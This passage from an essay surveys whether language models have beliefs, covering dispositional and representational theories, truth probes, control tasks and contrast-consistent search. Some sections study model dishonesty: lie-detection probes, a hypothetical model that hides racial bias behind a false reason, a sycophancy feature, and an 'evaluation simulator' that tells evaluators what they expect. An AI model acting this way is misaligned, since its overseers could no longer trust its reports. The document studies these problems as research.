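
If a model has a belief in this broad sense, many of its responses should fit together. Smolin and Wilder ran the best test of this so far, giving nine language models 500 cases in each of three domains. In one, the models read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, they read part of a game of Werewolf and judged whether a particular player was secretly a werewolf. In the third, they predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

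For every case they collected 16 outputs. Three were reports of how likely the proposition was: a probability, a choice among five probability ranges, and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, a model might be told to screen if the probability of disease was at least 10%, told that missing a case was nine times as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet that gained nine points if the patient was ill and lost one if not. An agent that maximises its expected score should say yes to all three at the same probabilities, since 9z is greater than 1 − z when z, the probability of disease, is greater than 0.1.

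Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. The probability that the model says yes to a given decision is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(z) = log(z / (1 − z)) and β > 0.

The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid that a linear probe uses. Each kind of decision has its own α and β, which stay fixed while z varies from case to case. The model is equally likely to say yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β. If β = 2 and α = 4.39, this happens at z = 0.1. The model then says yes about 18% of the time at z = 0.05 and about 84% of the time at z = 0.2. A larger β makes the probability of a yes rise more steeply around this point. Requiring the model's stated probability to equal z on average fixes the scale of z.

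These restrictions matter because one number could encode any behaviour if the formula connecting them were complicated enough. Here a higher z can only make "yes" more likely, and Yamin and colleagues tested for this kind of one-way relation.

Smolin and Wilder tested whether z, estimated from some of a model's outputs on a new case, would predict the rest. They predicted the 13 decisions from the three reports, and the reports from the decisions. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in outputs. The predictions were much worse for weaker models.

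Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference for any model in any domain. This is evidence against one kind of in-between case, where a model's statements depend on one quantity and its decisions on another, as Geraldine's roughly do, because a second number should have helped there. A more flexible formula for the decisions didn't help either.

For the best models, a probability obtained by asking once had over 90% of the predictive performance of z inferred from all the other outputs. Smolin and Wilder count only performance above chance, which is a concordance of 0.5, so if z inferred from the other outputs reached 0.90, 90% of its performance would be 0.86. Asking a capable model for a probability is therefore a good way to measure the number that organises its decisions, at least on questions like these, where it has no evident reason to mislead.

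The three versions of each decision also show how this view differs from the betting interpretation. Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form, though these differences largely disappeared in the strongest models. If a credence is a betting price, a model that is reluctant to bet in this way has a lower credence than its other decisions suggest. On the broader view, its reluctance can be a quirk, like Joe's stinginess, that affects how the model expresses its belief.

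Smolin and Wilder did not examine activations, so their results do not show whether one internal state produces the pattern of outputs or several mechanisms happen to give consistent results. The prompts also told the models to write out their reasoning before answering, which means a model could have kept its answers consistent by estimating a probability in the text each time and then applying the rule it had been given.

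The reasoning clearly affects the probability a model gives. In a further experiment with two of the models, Smolin and Wilder sampled several pieces of reasoning about the same case and asked for a probability several times after each. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically explained about half of the variation in the answers for that case. A probe applied before the reasoning starts would miss this part of the belief, though it might still predict which cases will get higher probabilities.

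The 16 outputs also cover only part of the profile Schwitzgebel describes. They all concern the same proposition, so they don't test whether the model draws further conclusions from it or reacts appropriately when it proves false.

### Choices and the reasons given for them

A model's choices and its explanations of them fit together less well. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four models, each with and without extended reasoning, repeatedly choose between two options. For example, two drugs might be rated low, medium or high on efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Neither option was better on every attribute. The model had to pick one and name the attribute that mattered most.

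Freedman and Toni fitted a simple formula, with a weight for each attribute, to each model's choices on 400 problems. The formulas predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems, across all models and themes. But the attribute the model named had the most influence in its formula only 61.0% of the time.

Some of the mismatches are harmless, because two attributes can matter almost equally. When the leading attribute was far ahead of the next one, disagreement fell to 11.0%. But errors in the formula don't explain all the rest. In 314 cases where the formula's attribute differed from the one the model had named, Freedman and Toni removed each from the problem in turn. Removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59.2% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the one the model had named.

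They conclude that the models have at most a weak form of belief that is confined to the decision at hand. This result doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder's, because a weight on safety is arguably closer to a preference than to a belief about the world. It is still a clear example of an in-between case, since a model that names safety but chooses by efficacy matches only part of the profile for believing that safety matters most. A probe trained on the attributes the model names would have different labels from one trained on the attributes that drive its choices, and neither set would label the belief itself.

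Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), ask whether models have the wider dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. They think good evidence has settled that models have internal representations of the world, and much of that evidence comes from probes. But they consider it an open question whether models have the dispositions to act. Models' behaviour in games suggests that they can form and carry out plans, but it isn't decisive, because a chatbot's outputs may not be stable enough for the pursuit of a goal to be the best explanation of them. The isolated decisions in Smolin and Wilder's work can't settle this, because they require no plan that lasts beyond one answer.

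### Do beliefs have profiles of their own?

Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, argue that a belief on its own doesn't dispose anyone to do anything. One person who believes it is 6:30 in the morning gets up to catch a train, while another goes back to sleep. What a person does depends on the belief together with everything else she thinks and wants. The belief in the beer example seems to have its own dispositional profile only because most people want similar things from a fridge.

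Schwitzgebel can include the desires in the dispositions, as when he says that the believer will go to the fridge if she wants a beer. Moore and Botterill reply that for most beliefs the list of such conditions would never end. They compare it to defining the distance between two towns by how long the journey takes by every possible means of transport. That definition is backwards, because the times depend on the distance.

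Other beliefs have too few dispositions to form a broad pattern. For most people, believing that Napoleon died on St Helena leads to little more than saying so when they want to be informative. Schwitzgebel could add that they will also infer that he died on an island. Much of what a language model has learned is like this. For such facts, a probe that predicts the model's sincere answers would come close to detecting the basis of all the dispositions that make up the belief.

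Moore and Botterill also explain in-between cases differently. Someone who can pick an old friend's name from a list but can't recall it has stored the name and has trouble retrieving it. Geraldine might have two conflicting beliefs that guide her at different times. If Moore and Botterill are right, a probe could in principle find a stored belief that the person's current behaviour doesn't show.

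The objection is strongest against the idea that each belief has a separate profile. Interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, so they expect one belief to produce different behaviour in agents who want different things. In Smolin and Wilder's formula, α and β likewise play roughly the role of desires, and z the role of belief. Moore and Botterill could accept the formula and say that z describes an internal cause of the outputs, and the outputs alone don't rule that out.

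### The lookup table

Another objection is based on an imagined machine that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation. It does no reasoning, but finds the conversation so far in a table and prints the reply next to it. If the table were well made, the machine would talk exactly like someone who believes that the bridge will hold, yet it seems absurd to say that the machine believes anything.

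No such machine could exist, because a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens allows about 10^518 different prompts of 100 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a good reason to think that any real system with such flexible behaviour must work in some other way. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It usually produced legal moves, although there are too many possible games to memorise, and probes could recover the contents of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%.

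But a definition of belief must also hold for impossible machines. Schwitzgebel considers a similar case, a block of balsa wood that always behaves as if it believed plaid dungarees were hideous. He says behaviourists and interpretationists must accept that the wood has this belief. His own account also requires the right experiences, so for him a table without any would be at best an in-between case, although it could still have belief\*. Anyone who thinks the table has no beliefs of any kind will want to add a condition about what causes the behaviour, and a probe could then provide evidence about whether a system meets that condition.

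Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models have beliefs. For an interpretationist, successful predictions leave little room for that denial. A sceptic who thinks that belief requires consciousness would need evidence that neither Smolin and Wilder's results nor an ordinary probe provides. If belief instead requires the right sort of internal state, it is reasonable to look for that state in the activations. Smolin and Wilder suggest that their method could help by specifying exactly which behaviour the state would have to explain.

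## The view that belief is an internal state with a role

Suppose Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, doesn't think about it for several days, then remembers and mentions it while watching a video about molluscs. The obvious explanation is that something stayed in Kai's memory and caused the remark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, most contemporary philosophers of mind accept roughly this picture. Representationalists build on it, holding that to believe a proposition is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right role, for instance by being available as a premise in reasoning.

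### Beliefs as causes

We normally explain people's dispositions by their beliefs, which is awkward if beliefs are just those dispositions. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, start from the point that a disposition never causes anything by itself. When a fragile glass breaks, the blow and the structure of the glass cause it to break. If belief is a disposition, it too needs a causal basis. They argue that this basis can't be a type of brain state, because there seems to be no general rule about which brain states go with which beliefs. The natural alternative is a mental representation, but a dispositionalist who accepts this is using representations to explain what beliefs were supposed to explain.

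A dispositionalist could answer that beliefs are like personality traits. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree that knowing someone is conscientious helps us predict that she has no credit card debt, even though her conscientiousness isn't part of the mechanism that makes her pay. But they reply that beliefs also serve as premises. If someone believes that it is raining, and that the match is off if it rains, those two beliefs lead her to conclude that the match is off, so the beliefs must be causes.

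The dispositionalist can still say that whatever underlies the first two dispositions produces the third. But some experiments suggest that the structure of what underlies them matters. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin (1956) asked some people to pick the spades and clubs from a pack of cards, and others to pick the non-diamonds and non-hearts. Both groups were looking for the same cards, but the second group was slower and made more mistakes. This makes sense if each person represents the task, because someone looking for non-diamonds and non-hearts has an extra step to take when they see a spade. A dispositionalist can include the slowness in the disposition, but that doesn't explain why people are slower.

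In another experiment Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum cite, Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people the sentence "If there is a 3 then there is an 8", then flashed a 3 too briefly for them to notice. This made them quicker to respond to an 8. Flashing an 8 didn't make them quicker to respond to a 3, so the effect followed the direction of the inference.

All of this evidence is about people, and a language model might produce similar behaviour by other means, as Schwitzgebel's alien does. In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel objects that representationalism commits us to too much about how minds are built, and that its defenders must explain which representations play the causal role. Researchers can at least investigate the second issue in a language model by altering one activation and seeing what changes.

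Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum agree with Moore and Botterill that Geraldine has two conflicting beliefs, and add that she stores them in separate parts of memory. The philosopher David Lewis noticed a similar split in himself. He had believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. If a model's beliefs are divided this way, a probe applied in one context may find only the belief that is active there.

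Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish what someone has stored from what she can work out. A person who knows that there are eight planets can infer that there are fewer than 127, but she has probably never stored that, and she should usually take longer to confirm it than something she has stored. If a model's activations contain the number of planets, a probe trained to predict whether that number is below 127 could succeed by making the comparison itself, even if the model has not stored the answer.

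### The state and the role

Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four causal relations that philosophers often associate with belief. People tend to form a belief when they reflect on other beliefs that imply it, or perceive the relevant thing in good conditions. The belief tends to produce an intention to act when combined with a desire, and it tends to make people assert the proposition when they are sincere. A dispositionalist is, in effect, a functionalist who defines belief only by its effects. Functionalists who include the causes have a reason to deny that the lookup table has beliefs, since it prints its replies without drawing any inferences.

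This leaves open whether the belief is the state that plays the role or the fact that some state plays it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) uses pain as an example, with the simplifying assumption that in humans injuries cause C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre, to fire, and that this firing causes wincing. Realizer functionalists say that human pain is the firing of C-fibres. Role functionalists say that pain is the more abstract property of being in some state that plays this role. The difference is like that between a ship's captain, who is a particular person, and the property of having a captain, which many ships share.

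Suppose an engineer's report produces an activation in the lorry-routing model with a large component in a certain direction. This component causes the model to say that the bridge will hold, send lorries over it and schedule later deliveries. Realizer functionalists identify the belief with the component, so on their view a good probe measures the belief itself. For a role functionalist, the belief is the model's property of having some state with these effects. The probe then measures the state that fills the role, and the researcher infers the belief from it.

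In practice, both need the same evidence. If someone copied the activation into a model whose later layers ignored this direction, a probe would return the same number, but the component would no longer play the role of a belief. Researchers therefore have to find out what a state does before they can say a probe of it measures belief.

The difference matters more when we compare systems. Another model might do the same job with a pattern spread over several layers. Role functionalists can say that the two models have the same belief, which is the main attraction of their view. Realizer functionalists can more easily explain how beliefs cause anything. If C-fibres fully explain a wince, it is hard to see what the abstract property of being in pain adds to the explanation. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson raised this problem for dispositions in general, so role functionalism may face some of the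 same problems that Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum find in dispositionalism.

On either version, the state that plays the role of belief is also the basis of the model's dispositions to speak and act, so belief and disposition are not mutually exclusive. A probe can therefore measure belief even if its readouts predict what the model will say, but there is reason for doubt if they predict nothing else. A state that makes the model say the bridge will hold, but has no effect on the routes it chooses or the inferences it draws, plays only a small part of the role.

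The role must also determine how strong the belief is. The probe converts a component of 1 into a readout of 0.73 because of how it was fitted to its labels. If the component is a credence of 0.73, it should lead the model to send a lorry across as long as the loss from a collapse would be less than about 2.7 times the gain from a safe crossing, since 0.73/0.27 is about 2.7. The betting interpretation connects credence to choice in much the same way, but here the credence is the internal state, which can exist even when other states stop it from affecting any choice.

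Functionalists disagree about how detailed the role should be. Some take it from common sense, while Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take it from psychology. In one of their examples, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had people do a boring task and then offered them $1 or $20 to tell others it was fun. Those who got $1 later said they had liked the task more than those who got $20 did. The proposed explanation is that lying for so little conflicted with their belief that they were good people, and they relieved the resulting discomfort by coming to believe what they had said.

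If a state must cause this sort of discomfort to count as a belief, a system that never feels discomfort has no beliefs. Critics call such requirements chauvinistic because they rule out minds that differ from ours only in detail. A probe might find a state that meets the common-sense definition but not the psychological one.

### Looking inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria that are closer to common sense and decision theory. They count a representation in a language model as belief-like to the extent that it meets standards of accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

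Researchers usually measure human credences through choices. For example, they can ask someone for a probability x and pay her 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the proposition is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If her credence is p, she expects to receive

1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²,

which is highest when x = p. With a credence of 0.7, she would earn $0.79 on average by reporting it honestly and $0.70 by claiming to be certain. Paying a language model for its reports is no easier than paying it for its bets, and Herrmann and Levinstein add that models' behaviour is limited. On the other hand, researchers can see and alter everything inside a model, and can restart it with no memory of the last test. We have much less access to the inside of a human head.

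Herrmann and Levinstein wrote this in 2024, and the behavioural evidence has improved since. Yamin and colleagues and Smolin and Wilder both got useful results from models' choices without paying the models. Another of Herrmann and Levinstein's reasons has held up better, which is that a model's explanation of a decision may not match how the model made it. For example, a model that interviews job applicants might reject some because of their race but say they lacked experience.

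**Accuracy.** The readouts should be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. Readouts meant as credences should do well on a scoring rule like the one above. This matters because beliefs are worth attributing to a model only if they help explain its success, and false beliefs rarely would. Donald Davidson thought anyone interpreting an unknown language must similarly start by assuming that its speakers are mostly right. Researchers can test accuracy with settled facts that the probe did not see in training, but not with unsettled questions such as whether humans have free will.

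A model might be trained entirely on forged documents that consistently exaggerate the strength of bridges and get much else wrong. Its representation of what is true could be coherent, work the same way for every subject and guide its plans, yet be inaccurate. Such a model seems to have false beliefs rather than none. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that for models trained on specially selected data, it might be better to ask whether the beliefs are reasonable given the evidence. They prefer accuracy in general because nobody knows which falsehoods a model ought to believe after reading most of the internet.

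**Coherence.** The readouts should roughly obey the laws of probability, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and extend to combinations of sentences. If a probe gives 0.9 for "Seven is larger than two" and 0.2 for "Two is smaller than seven", there is no good way to say what the model believes.

Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be 90% confident that it is even and 90% confident that it is odd. A representation could give both readouts and still be accurate about every settled fact, have the same form for every subject and guide the model's output, so it would fail only on coherence. An accuracy test would miss this fault because it uses only settled questions, and the true answers to those are always consistent with one another.

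**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method should work across different topics. Researchers can test this by training a probe on statements about cities and applying it to statements about plants. If it works there, they have some reason to trust it on topics they have no labels for, which is where they most need it.

In a toy model with two numbers in each activation, the truth of statements about cities might affect only the first number, and the truth of statements about bridges only the second. A separate probe for each subject could give accurate and coherent readouts, and the model could use both numbers to produce its text. But a probe trained on cities would not work on statements about bridges. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

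**Use.** The model should use the representation as a belief when generating text. In their example, someone going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers shift the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards the false end of the truth direction. If the model then recommends the newspaper, this is evidence that the representation guided its answer. If it still recommends the umbrella however they change the activation, the representation may be an unused by-product, even if it is accurate, coherent and uniform.

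Testing whether a model uses a representation is easier when we know the model's goal. For example, changing the representation of "people" from plural to singular should make a model continue with "is" instead of "are". Chalmers describes a similar test on the Othello model. Researchers edited the activations to change the tile on one square from black to white, and the model's moves became more appropriate to a white tile there. Belief is harder to test this way, because a model whose goal is to inform us and one whose goal is to deceive us both do better with true beliefs but use them to write different things.

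Herrmann and Levinstein hold that a representation can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree. People's beliefs aren't perfectly coherent either, and we still find it useful to attribute beliefs to them. This kind of degree is different from a credence. A representation might be only roughly belief-like and give a readout of 0.99, or meet every criterion well and give 0.5. Degrees also make it hard to compare a very accurate representation that the model hardly uses with a less accurate one that controls most of its output. (Researchers put the four criteria to an experimental test in 2026, which bears mainly on the question of use.)

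### Standards that depend on the researcher

Herrmann and Levinstein count a representation as a belief only if it plays a belief-like role in the model and is also useful to us. A representation that played the role wouldn't count if we had no practical way to measure or interpret it. This is a strange condition, since a person's beliefs don't depend on whether anyone else can discover them.

The problem is especially clear with uniformity. Suppose someone finds a rule that predicts where the toy model represents the truth about each subject. A single method now works for both cities and bridges, so the representation counts as more uniform even though the model hasn't changed.

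They answer that the requirement stays the same, because the method must always work across many subjects, but what meets it depends on the methods available. For example, a model might judge "A" and "B" in earlier layers and "A and B" in a later one. A method that took this into account could read from several layers and still be uniform. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no internal representation. Their criteria are meant specifically for people trying to interpret language models.

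This defence is reasonable if the criteria are standards for measuring beliefs, but less convincing if they are tests of whether a model has any. Coherence and use concern the role itself, so a serious failure on either is evidence that a representation isn't a belief. A failure on uniformity may show only that the probe has a limited range, and a failure on accuracy may show that the model is badly informed.

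### Goals, suppositions and beliefs

A model that represents "The bridge will hold" may believe it, have it as a goal, or be supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers calls the attempt to identify such attitudes propositional interpretability. His long-term aim is a system that logs a model's most important attitudes as they occur. A log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself.

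Chalmers takes the idea from a problem David Lewis set in 1974, which was to work out what a man called Karl believes and desires, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis let the interpreter use facts about Karl's brain, whereas Davidson had allowed only facts about behaviour. Nobody could collect all the facts about a person's brain, but researchers can obtain nearly all the corresponding facts about a language model.

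On this view, identifying a belief requires finding the role a state plays as well as its content. The concepts "kill" and "humans" would be active both in a plan to kill humans and in a rule against it, and the same proposition can be believed, pursued as a goal or supposed. If a state is the belief that the bridge will hold, strengthening it should make the model more willing to send lorries across. If it is the goal that the bridge should hold, strengthening it might make the model order repairs or keep heavy lorries away. If it is a supposition, the model should draw conclusions from it without relying on them when it plans the route. A probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones does not test for any of these differences.

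Chalmers points out that most theories of how internal states get their content appeal to information (what a state correlates with) or use (what it leads the system to do). Probes rely on information, and steering can add evidence about use. But probes for goals, like probes for credences, would need labelled examples.

Ordinary probes also need a separate set of labels for each proposition, so they can't discover a thought that nobody anticipated. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) reduced this problem by training one probe to find names and another to find countries, then using a third method to detect which name went with which country. They could then recover propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". Chalmers considers this promising, but it is far from an open-ended log, because the researchers chose the types of proposition in advance.

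Sparse autoencoders, networks trained to re-describe each activation using a few features from a very large set, don't need such labels. Researchers at Anthropic used them to find millions of features in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers notes that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. The feature may therefore indicate a behavioural disposition without representing any proposition that the model believes or wants to be true.

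## The view that probes have found only correlates

Sceptics suspect that probes of language models often find patterns in the activations that vary with the truth of a statement but are not the model's beliefs and do not affect anything it says or does. Similarly, a botanist can accurately tell from the widths of a tree's rings which years were dry, but the tree has no beliefs about past droughts and does nothing on the basis of the record.

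### Information in the model and information in the probe

Suppose the lorry-routing model computes a number that is high for true statements and low for false ones, but every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe could read it perfectly. If researchers deleted it, the model would still give the same answers and choose the same routes, so the number isn't the basis of any disposition to speak or act. It might still predict the model's answers without causing them, because the same evidence could produce both.

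The probe may also have learned the facts itself instead of reading them from the activations. Suppose a model's activations for "Tripoli is a city in Libya" recorded only the sentence's words and their order. A large probe trained on enough labelled sentences could learn which cities are in which countries and give the right readouts, but that knowledge would be in the probe, not the activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the general point that if activations preserve everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

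Hewitt and Liang's paper also introduced a check that has become standard. They studied ELMo, an early language model, using probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

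A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, which used meaningless labels. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Its high accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence about ELMo, because it could do nearly as well with meaningless labels. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced accuracy on the real task.

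A control task is a harder test than shuffling the labels of individual examples, which is what Bortoletto and colleagues did. It keeps a regularity that a probe can memorise in training and apply to new examples, which shuffled labels do not.

Researchers can design a control to test for a shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would help it recover an answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting where an activation came from. One control therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis outperformed it.

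Control tasks may overstate how much a probe learns by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests suggested that it was learning little by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe, since the activations may make words easy to identify.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as evidence that the activations genuinely encode the property. But a probe for the unused number in the lorry-routing model could pass any control task, because control tasks don't measure what the model does with the information.

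### Probes trained on true and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell's *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) was an early attempt to use a model's activations to classify statements as true or false. They collected 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions, about half of them true. Their probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they applied it to two models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2-7b, training on five topics at a time and testing on the sixth. This was sensible, because a probe that had only memorised facts about its training topics would not work on a new one.

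Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, with an extra set of 10,000 statements about capital cities. The probes again did well on topics they had not seen in training, with accuracies from 69% to 97%. Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They tested the probes on negated scientific facts before and after adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set:

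| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Since about half the negated statements were true, guessing would have scored about 50%. A probe that ignored the word "doesn't" would be wrong about a negated statement whenever it was right about the original, so it would score a little under 20%. The probes seem to have partly ignored the word.

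A toy example shows how this can happen even if the model represents truth. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, while another is 1 if the things mentioned go together, such as the earth, orbiting and the sun, and −1 if they don't. The two numbers are always equal on statements without negation, so a probe trained only on those could rely on either. On negated statements the numbers are always opposite, so a probe that relies on the second is always wrong.

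The additional training should have helped separate the two, but it helped only a little. However, the test may have been less demanding of the model than it looks. Negated statements made up only about 3% of the training set, so a probe could fit that set well while mostly ignoring them.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that better training sets wouldn't remove the underlying problem. Many properties other than truth could fit the same labels, such as being true and commonly believed, being true or asserted in textbooks, or being accepted by scientists. Researchers can rule out some of these, for instance by using popular misconceptions to distinguish truth from common belief. But they can only use statements they are sure are true or false, so they can't include a true statement that every well-informed person would label false. Probes are most useful on questions that nobody can yet answer,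 and on those questions such properties might differ from truth.

They add that a probe's probabilities can be accurate without being the model's credences, and give the example of an uncle who is always wrong about share prices. Reversing his predictions gives excellent forecasts, but those forecasts aren't his opinions, and he doesn't use them when he buys shares.

### Probes trained without labels

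Burns, Ye, Klein and Steinhardt had already proposed a way to avoid labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their idea was that truth has a logical structure that few other features of a model share, since a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with pairs of texts such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Researchers record the activations for both and rescale each group to remove the obvious difference between texts ending in "Yes" and texts ending in "No". They then train a probe p to minimise the average, over all pairs, of

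[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²,

where p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) are the readouts for the two texts. The first term is zero when the readouts add up to 1. Without the second, the probe could achieve a perfect score by returning 0.5 for everything.

If the readouts are 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Readouts of 0.6 and 0.4 are perfectly consistent but have a loss of 0.16, and changing them to 0.99 and 0.01 reduces the loss to 0.0001. Training therefore pushes readouts towards 0 and 1 however uncertain the model is. As Levinstein and Herrmann point out, the method could at best show which statements a model believes, not how strongly.

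The loss also stays the same if every readout is swapped with its partner, so it doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Researchers choose the end that gives the higher accuracy, so a probe can't score below 50%.

Burns and colleagues reported accuracies often above 80%, and slightly better on average than those of the models' own answers. This raised the hope of catching a model that represented a statement as true while writing that it was false. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on LLaMA 30B with simple statements and their negations, the loss was very low but the accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average readout was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for those with one. The probe had learned to detect negation, even though the rescaling should have prevented this.

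Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss can't distinguish truth from other features. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe could assign p(x⁺) = 1 and p(x⁻) = 0 when the question has the feature, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two readouts always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. The proof shows only that such a probe exists mathematically. The probe that training finds depends on which features stand out in the activations.

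Researchers tested contrast-consistent probes on film reviews, using activations from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The probes were meant to classify each review as positive or negative. When they added "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the probes instead separated the two words perfectly, as did simpler methods based on the largest differences between activations.

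In a more realistic version, each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and included her view, chosen at random, of whether the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may not have been tracking an opinion, since they could have succeeded by detecting whether the word for Alice's view matched the word at the end of the prompt.

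In another experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the final example, but earlier examples showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. When the final text was about a company, almost half the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would give instead of the correct one. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting values.

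The activations still contained the information about the reviews, and Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary probes trained on labels worked well in all their experiments. The attempt to identify the right feature by its logical structure failed. They expect more sophisticated methods to have the same problem, because representing what many different people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and those people's beliefs can be just as consistent as the model's own.

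### Attributing credences to models

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, consider what researchers are claiming when they say that a model is 75% confident. They defend three claims:

- Researchers generally mean such statements literally. Many of them want models to report their confidence honestly, which would make no sense if they were only trying to extract well-calibrated numbers.
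- It is plausible that models have credences, but the evidence is inconclusive.
- Even if models have credences, the usual techniques may not measure them.

The third claim concerns three techniques that use a model's outputs: asking for a probability, asking the same question many times and counting the answers, and reading the probability of the token "Yes". Keeling and Street object to the first because software picks the reported number partly at random. Repeating the question reduces this problem, but the spread of answers then depends on temperature, a setting that the user controls and that presumably doesn't affect the model's credence. If "Yes" and "No" are the only options and the model's raw scores for them are 1 and 0, the probability of "Yes" is 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2.

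They suggest using a temperature of 1, as in training, and sampling from the whole vocabulary, but add that nobody has explained why the resulting frequencies should match the model's credences. Another problem is that credences are about propositions, not tokens. It is easy to add up the probabilities of "Yes", "yes" and "sure", but there is no obvious way to count "probably", and rewording the question changes the probabilities.

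Randomness alone is a weak objection to asking a model for a probability, because many useful instruments are noisy. A more serious objection is that we have no reason to trust the typical answer, but Smolin and Wilder have since supplied part of a reason by showing that capable models' stated probabilities predict many of their decisions. This finding fits a broad dispositional view better than it fits Keeling and Street's view that credences are mental states that cause behaviour.

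Keeling and Street discuss probes separately, as evidence for the second claim. They accept that if a probe predicts truth better than chance, the activations contain information about truth. But a model might have desires about the propositions instead of beliefs, and if the strengths of those desires happened to correlate with the propositions' truth, a probe would perform just as well. Even a belief-like representation might not come in degrees.

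### Training a model to report what it believes

If reading a model's beliefs is difficult, one alternative is to train the model to report them. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that rewarding good answers can't guarantee that the model will do so. They call an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable, and compare an honest model with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct.

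In one of their examples, a model is trained to say whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every training label is right, a model that says whether the code is correct and a model that says what the engineer would conclude earn the same reward. They give different answers only later, on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If training does not favour either of two models that perform equally well, it may produce the second one, the evaluation simulator.

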